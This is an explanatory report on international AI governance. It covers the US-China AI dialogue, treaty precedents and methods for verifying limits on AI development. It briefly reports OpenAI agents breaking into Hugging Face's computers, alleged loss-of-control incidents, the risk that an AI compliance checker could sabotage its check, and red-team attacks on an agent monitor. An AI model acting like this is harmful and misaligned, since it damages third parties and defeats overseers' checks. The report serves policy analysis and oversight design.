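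Governments would have to find the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and let inspectors stay in the data centres. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could keep making models more capable without using more computing. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, because enforcing it requires looking into researchers' work, which counting chips does not. Governments also cannot easily tell forbidden research from permitted research. The draft's methods for doing so include interviews and whistleblowers.

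States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, the coalition would disrupt those states' development of superintelligence. A pause would be hard to sustain without such measures. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. But a coalition that is prepared to disrupt another country's laboratories risks armed conflict, and that country may not share its view of the danger from superintelligence.

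They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose the benefits of better models, inspections could leak secrets, and authoritarian governments might misuse some of the new powers. Accepting these drawbacks is reasonable if the chance of extinction is anywhere near the 10% that they say many experts accept. If it is far lower, the conditional treaty is the better choice because it gives up much less for a similar kind of protection.

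In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. The agreement was meant to halt progress before AI could automate AI research. A year later, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing that kind of work, so a government that adopted the draft now would start from a worse position than it would have in 2025.

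### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi put AI on their agenda at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Officials then prepared for talks in September. In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) described these as the first talks between the two governments in Trump's second term to deal only with AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN).

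The presidents met again in Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of the results. The seventh item sets up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences from the two governments, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. The difference is harmless in itself, but it is a poor start for governments that will have to agree on what counts as an incident.

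The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they also have not named anyone to staff the channel or said what happens after an alert. Experts interviewed by the US broadcaster VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would expect a warning when an autonomous agent breaks into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would expect the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. By Chan's standard, the attack on Hugging Face might not have led to a call.

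Each government would also need a way to learn about incidents at its own companies before it could warn the other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement by the two presidents will create "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds.

Earlier hotlines give some reason for hope. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any nuclear accident that risked starting a war. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. AI incidents add a difficulty, because a government that reports one reveals something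 about what its most advanced systems can do.

### Bessent's account and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York in November. Besides the exchange on testing, he expected the two sides to share good practice on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). He spoke of the incident channel as still being set up, and iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) also presents it as something the US hoped to get from the coming talks. So the channel was probably not working yet, two months after the presidents had agreed to it.

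In September, he had also named dangers the dialogue might address, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). Both governments have a clear interest in preventing these, even while they compete.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA did not find this agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI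 and keep it under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

The understanding therefore rests on one American official's description. It resembles a November 2024 agreement, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it would apply to many more operations. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, a general who approved a week of drone attacks in advance would technically have been involved in all of them. Neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance either, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

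The promise probably changes little for now, since neither military has much reason to let software start a war. It would be harder to keep if faster weapons made waiting for human approval a disadvantage in battle. The Pentagon is already moving in that direction, and in September it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

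None of this limits how fast American or Chinese companies may develop AI. After the summit, Trump said both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports, but he ruled out anything that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the race for supremacy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Beijing objected to the American chip rule of 16 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

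UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but neither government had published any results from it by early December. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would go further than exchanging good practice, because it could lead to a shared obligation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, was less hopeful after the Washington summit, saying that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

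### The United Nations and the summits

China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, and a yearly meeting where governments discuss policy. Neither can make binding rules, and both exclude military AI. The following month, the United States told the Security Council that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

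The UN Security Council can bind every state, as it did in 2004 when it required all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. A resolution would be much faster than a treaty because no parliament has to ratify it. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council could extend a US–China agreement to other countries but could not replace one.

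Governments have also held a series of AI summits. At the first, in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Later hosts gave more attention to economic benefits, and the name changed from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in 2026. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The summits have led companies to make promises, such as those in Seoul, but have not led to treaty negotiations.

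### The Montreal Protocol

An international agreement can start out modest and become strict, as the one protecting the ozone layer did. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention that required little more than cooperation in research. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, within about a decade.

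The Montreal Protocol would take effect only once at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled, had ratified it. A country could therefore ratify early without fear of being bound while its main competitors were not. An AI treaty could likewise take effect only when the states with most of the world's advanced chips had joined. In a stag hunt, where each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to, such a clause provides much of the assurance that the parties need.

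Parties also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped selling to them. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, which is the kind of pressure Nordhaus wants for climate clubs. The parties also helped developing countries by giving them ten extra years to make the cuts and, from 1990, a fund that paid for their new equipment. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009.

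The treaty's procedure for tightening its limits may be even more useful for AI. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all parties without a new round of ratification. In 1990 the parties turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. A treaty with a computing threshold could let its parties lower it the same way. Great powers would probably insist on a veto, because they would have far more to lose than any country did from a faster phase-out of CFCs.

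The Montreal Protocol's success is weaker evidence about whether states would agree to slow AI. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for CFCs, but AI developers have no substitute for a more capable model. American officials also calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, because the cuts would prevent so many skin cancers. Neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks it would gain from slowing AI alone.

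### The Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Biological Weapons Convention failed. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Around the time the treaty took effect, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories that secretly developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and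 President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so for about twenty years it kept to the ban while the Soviet Union expanded its program. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the United States cooperated while its rival defected. The damage was limited because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that stopped developing AI might have no comparable protection against one that continued in secret.

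Sverdlovsk also shows how the incident channel could fail. The Soviet government had every reason to lie about the accident, since the truth would have exposed its violation. China and the United States have not promised to stop anything, so today they can report an accident without admitting to a violation. If they ever agree on limits, a laboratory accident might reveal a breach, and the government responsible would have a reason to hide it. The channel would then be least reliable for the most important accidents.

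Governments tried in the 1990s to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would risk exposing the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI developers could make the same complaint about inspectors in their data centres. But AI inspectors would at least know what to look for, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, whereas a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons.

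### Is a treaty indispensable or out of reach?

The case for a treaty is that company agreements, national laws and a safety club without China cannot reliably restrain developers in both the United States and China. If AI development has to slow for years, both countries have to restrain their companies, and each needs proof that the other is doing so. Neither can send inspectors into the other's data centres without permission.

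This argument is convincing for long-term limits on development but weaker for other measures. Testing standards can spread without a treaty, as banking rules did after 1988. Two governments could also slow down informally, each monitoring the other through its intelligence services and holding back only as long as the other did. Such an arrangement would be quicker to make than a treaty, but it would also be quicker to end. It would break down easily if one side misread the other's actions, because they would have no agreed definition of a violation and no procedure for settling disputes.

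People who consider a treaty out of reach cite obstacles besides Trump's opposition. In a 2024 article in Chatham House's journal *International Affairs*, Huw Roberts and colleagues describe two structural barriers to global AI governance: states compete over AI for wealth and power, and the international institutions that might help them cooperate already work badly. Both barriers would remain after a change of president. Roberts and his colleagues therefore recommend strengthening existing institutions rather than creating a powerful new one.

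Their point about institutions applies less to an agreement that starts with two governments, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Washington and Beijing don't need 190 other states to agree before they restrain their own companies. Their rivalry is the harder obstacle, though it could weaken if both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other. As of 2026, they have not reached that point.

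Many critics also doubt that China would enforce limits on its own developers. The Montreal Protocol provides a test case. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. The next year, another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided factories, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to their earlier level.

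Illegal production went on for years in China despite its powerful government, but China did act once foreign scientists had evidence, and it stayed in the treaty. An AI agreement would probably be harder to enforce. CFC-11 drifts across borders, where other countries can measure it, and the state had no reason to protect the small factories that made it to produce cheap foam. A secret AI project might belong to the state itself. Chinese officials also have doubts about the United States, which has changed its chip policy repeatedly since 2022 and has left the Paris Agreement twice.

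Time may be the most serious problem, since Amodei fears a disaster within a year and treaties often take several years. Governments can move faster after a scare. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had discussed a nuclear test ban since 1958 without success. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they finished a partial ban in less than two weeks, and it took effect in October. They managed this by banning only tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, and both superpowers continued those for nearly three more decades.

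## Checking compliance

Like the 1963 nuclear test ban, an agreement on AI works best when each side can see what the other is doing. How hard it is to verify compliance depends on what the agreement restricts.

### From releases to research

A model's public release is the easiest thing to check, because the developer's rivals can use the model the same day and run their own tests on it. They may still argue about what the results mean.

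The data centre and power supply for a large training run are hard to hide, but from outside they look much the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, somebody needs access to the building or the company's records.

Checking all the computing power in use is harder still, because the parties have to show that no forbidden run took place anywhere. Inspecting one data centre achieves little if the run took place in another, so inspectors need to know where nearly all the relevant chips are and roughly what each has been used for.

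Restrictions on research are the hardest to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, and the draft treaty against superintelligence, which he co-wrote, would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Larger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

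### Counting and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey how states could check on each other when a well-funded government may be trying to cheat. They favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make advanced chips, while a cheating government can spread its work over many buildings.

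The simplest method is a registry backed by inspection. Each owner declares its chips, inspectors visit to count them, and cameras show whether any leave the building. Governments could start immediately if they were willing to admit the inspectors. But the initial count would miss chips that smugglers have already moved, so the registry would be incomplete from the start.

A chip could also prove its location, without anyone entering the building, by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal must come from within about 1,500 kilometres. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it cannot seem nearer, and using several servers narrows down the area. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and if someone extracts that key, another device can answer in the chip's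 place. Scher and Thiergart therefore think manufacturers would probably have to make chips more resistant to tampering first.

### What the chips have been doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, the owner can log what the chips do and show that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run. This is much harder under a strict limit than a loose one. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. In 90 days, they provide 21.6 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ calculations, the limit in the draft treaty, takes about 278,000 chip-hours, or 1.3% of the total, so the owner would have to account for almost 99% of the chips' time. If the limit were 10²⁶ calculations, a forbidden run would take 27.8 million chip-hours, which is more than the chips provide in 90 days.

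Inspectors also have to know that the log is true. They could pick entries at random, run the same work again and compare the results. If 1.3% of equally sized entries are false, the chance of finding at least one by re-running n of them is 1 − 0.987ⁿ. That is about 73% for 100 entries and 95% for 230. But the data centre that repeats the work would handle the developer's code and data, so both sides would have to trust it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

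Another method, which doesn't require looking at code, is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas chips that serve users send out little more than text. Inspectors could require chips to be grouped in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. These sets could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because it requires only physical access to the chips and minor changes to existing technology.

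A more ambitious design adds a secure processor to each chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner declared, or control which other chips it connects to. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In June 2026, Scher listed checks on chip use among methods that still need significant research and development.

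Secure hardware could also help rivals test each other's models. Some Nvidia chips can already run code that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's secrets. A developer could use this to prove its model's score under a perplexity limit like the one Pachocki proposed, without handing over the model. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a capable state, and running a test securely doesn't make its results more informative.

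### Whistleblowers and interviews

People can reveal projects that no chip registry covers. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find secret projects, and governments already know how to use both. He suggests copying a US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects whistleblowers from retaliation and gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. For whistleblowers in other countries, asylum for themselves and their families could matter more than money.

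Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, few enough to make interviews practical. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors question staff and lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so a strong treaty power may do little if governments are reluctant to use it.

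Whistleblowers can also be slow to come forward. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade before a defector described it, and someone cheating on an AI agreement would need far less time to build a lasting lead. Whistleblowing will become much less useful if AI systems take over research, because fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing.

For organisations that admit to working on AI, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and alert inspectors only when it finds forbidden research, so that they would not see everything else. He warns that such a system might be fooled or might sabotage the check. The team that investigated the attack on Hugging Face had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan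 Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' findings were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident, which suggests caution about automated checks.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the step that would make it possible to verify any promise to slow down. They would work inside a company for a long time, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

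Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun arrangements with outside organisations, on quite different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms.

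| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of earlier runs |
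| What the company can keep from the public | Narrowly defined passages, which METR may challenge publicly | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Confidential information and all results about models used only internally |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval before it publishes.

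OpenAI's evaluators are further from the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Transluce rejects that description of its own pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that some can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but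 Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

The restriction on internal models matters most for pacing, because a company racing in secret would use models it had not released, and Transluce could not tell the public about those. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but rival companies learn nothing from that report.

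Payment has been a smaller problem so far. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, and METR relies on donations. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks its role looks much like contract work. Each company also chooses its evaluators and negotiates their terms. This is a more serious weakness, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be agreeable even if nobody pays it.

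Access can still produce useful findings. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is the sort of information a pacing agreement would need. Google and Meta have given less access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in early 2026 in which they, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave METR access to their best internal models and approved which confidential details METR could disclose.

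Evaluators also need to report quickly. In September, OpenAI published principles that would give companies time to fix problems before an assessor discloses them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if a company has broken a promise to slow down, it would only make rivals wait longer before they can respond.

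### Matching the checks to the agreement

Companies in the same country could probably use embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers to verify a limit on large training runs. A company would find it hard to hide such a run from evaluators who could see its computing records and question its staff. The evaluators could tell rivals only whether the company had kept to the limit, which would protect trade secrets and reduce the antitrust risk of exchanging training plans. But every company would need to grant similar access, and the current terms differ widely. A waiting period like Anthropic's would be harder to check, because the evaluators would have to judge which research counts as safety work.

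A regulator can inspect a company without its consent. Scher's example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept its own full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The plants do not choose these inspectors or decide what they may report. A legislature could give an AI agency the same power and require companies to keep records and produce them on request, on top of the audits some bills already require. Courts can force disclosure too. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The claim is unproven, but the lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents that an invited evaluator might never see.

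Rival states would accept much less inspection. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's officials work inside its best laboratories, where they could learn how to copy the models. Chip counts, cameras and limits on connections between chips reveal far less. Each state could also monitor the other with its own satellites and intelligence services. American and Soviet (later Russian) arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 expressly allowed such monitoring and forbade interference with it.

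The verification methods available to states now tend to be intrusive, and those that would protect secrets best are not ready. Scher and Thiergart say that access can often make up for missing technology, so inspectors who can walk around a data centre may not need tamper-proof chips. But the less two governments trust each other, the less access they will give. In an early agreement, the United States and China could therefore verify a limit on large training runs more easily than a limit on research.

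### Better algorithms and scattered training

Two trends make all these checks less reliable. The first is algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality about every eight months. At that rate, if 5,000 chips can train a dangerous model in three months today, 625 chips could do it in the same time two years from now, and about 78 could in four years. The whole run would then fit inside one of the 128-chip groups described above, so slow connections between groups would no longer prevent it. Negotiators could lower the limit to keep up, but data centres would then have to account for a larger share of their chips' time.

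This is the main argument for restricting research as well as training. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the computing needed would halve every 80 months or more instead of every eight. He calls the figure speculative, and it is probably optimistic, because the remaining researchers could pursue the most promising ideas first and use AI systems to help them.

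Scher also proposes a way to limit the damage from research that inspectors miss. A secret team could test new methods on a few chips but would want a large cluster to make full use of them, so inspectors could check the code of training runs in declared data centres for undisclosed methods. This would not stop a team with its own large secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem.

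The second trend is distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on one model. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could together provide 100,000, although each might look too small to matter. Developers with nothing to hide usually prefer a few large data centres, but a ban would give cheats a reason to spread out. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites, which would raise the cost and affect more companies. But spreading a project out also means that more people have to know about it, and any of them could report it.

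### Does verification have to come first?

Governments are reluctant to promise restraint if they cannot check that others are complying, and equally reluctant to admit inspectors before deciding that restraint is worthwhile. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support in their survey, so their conclusion that states could probably verify many agreements does not show that states will want to. They also say that most of the methods they describe need years of development. If governments wait for political agreement before starting this work, the tools may not be ready when they are needed.

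Better verification can also make agreement more likely, at least between governments in a stag hunt, where each side may need only proof of the other's restraint to agree.

Nuclear testing shows how an agreement and the means of checking it can develop together. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited the size of underground tests, but the US did not ratify it for 16 years, partly because of doubts about verification. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Two years later the governments measured explosions at each other's sites in a joint experiment. They then negotiated new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

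Some political will had to exist before the seismometers were installed, because Mikhail Gorbachev's government first had to let the Americans in. But admitting a few scientists was a much smaller decision than accepting permanent inspections. The United States and China could begin on a similar scale by letting inspectors count the chips in one commercial data centre in each country. Neither country would have to slow its AI development or reveal how it trains its models.

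## The four instruments under the same pressures

Evaluators and inspectors may discover that a developer has broken a limit, but the possible responses depend on the instrument. The five cases below test company agreements, domestic regulation, safety clubs and treaties under the same pressures. Each assumes that the parties are trying to slow AI development, which is the hardest kind of cooperation to sustain.

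### One company secretly pulls ahead

Suppose an American developer trains a model far beyond the agreed limit and uses it only for its own research. Its rivals might not suspect anything, because leading developers already keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that this practice hides about two months of the American lead over China.

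Under a company agreement, embedded evaluators might find the model but be unable to tell anyone outside the company, as Transluce's terms with OpenAI show. If rivals did find out, they could respond only by racing too, which would not eliminate the lead of the company that cheated.

A regulator with the powers proposed in the FRONTIER Act could order the developer to stop using the model. Even if the order came quickly, the developer would keep whatever its researchers had already learned.

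Clubs and treaties depend on the cheating company's government to act, and that government may welcome the lead. Other members of a chip club could hardly punish the United States, because they need its technology. Under a treaty, China could respond by dropping its limits, so one company's cheating might end the agreement. Domestic regulation therefore deals best with a secret lead, provided it covers internal models.

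### A capable rival stays outside

Chinese developers are the outsiders that matter most to an American agreement. Most of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. No agreement can recall a model once people have copied it. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly don't cover open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

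How much the members can hold back depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate figures for general ability and cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the counterpart of America's CAISI. ChinaTalk takes Epoch's average lag of seven months for Chinese models and adds two months to account for models that American developers have not released.

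| Estimate | What it compares with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4, five fields | About 8 months |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese models, allowing for unreleased American ones | About 9 months |

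UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind the best American models at hacking. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Some observers still think the gap has almost closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat leading American models at one kind of coding in July.

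China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%. But a small difference in scores can represent months of work. Epoch AI estimates a four-month lag, which it equates with 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), the gap could widen to nine months as the United States tightens its chip controls and developers make their models harder to copy.

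The earlier example of a three-month wait follows a general rule. If the members slow to a fraction f of their normal speed and outsiders do not slow, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − f) months. At half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months and a four-month lead lasts eight. If the members stop completely, the two leads last seven and four months.

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind a leader. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That should give the US laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better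 one.

If American developers held each new model back for six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shorten the lead, though by less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would then lose about three months of their lead. The estimate is rough, because there is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps.

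Politicians may not accept such calculations. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and that they should make that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If the fear of China is mostly psychological, as Qian argues, a bigger lead may not produce more restraint.

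Companies that agree to slow down have little power over outsiders, although they can make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut by 90–99% the data that distillers collect from its models to train their own, but ChinaTalk reports that Chinese resellers still offer access to Anthropic's models. A national law also has little power over developers abroad, though it binds every developer at home. A treaty without China would last only as long as its members kept their lead over Chinese developers.

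A club handles this case best, because it can offer outsiders a reason to join. In November, Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build its own, but that it was probably "many years behind" (The Straits Times). If he is right, the club's leverage from chips could last much longer than the American lead in models.

### A new government opposes the rules

A company agreement can survive an election because it does not need the government's consent. But a hostile administration could prosecute the companies under antitrust law or stop pressing them to cooperate. The White House accord is especially vulnerable if the government loses interest, because it has no regulator to keep it going.

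Statutes last longer than presidential orders. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report very large training runs, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Repealing a federal law takes a majority in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate. But a president who dislikes a law can weaken it sooner by understaffing the regulator or by not using its powers. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would be particularly easy to leave unused, because an official decides when to use it.

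Clubs that depend on American chips are vulnerable to policy changes in Washington, as the abandonment of Biden's export system showed. International agreements can collapse when one side leaves, even if the other is complying. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

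The current understanding between Washington and Beijing depends heavily on Trump and Xi. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office. A bipartisan US statute is the safest of the available options, especially if it leaves stricter state laws in force.

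### A serious accident

Forecasters think a serious accident or attack involving AI is more likely than not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 70%.

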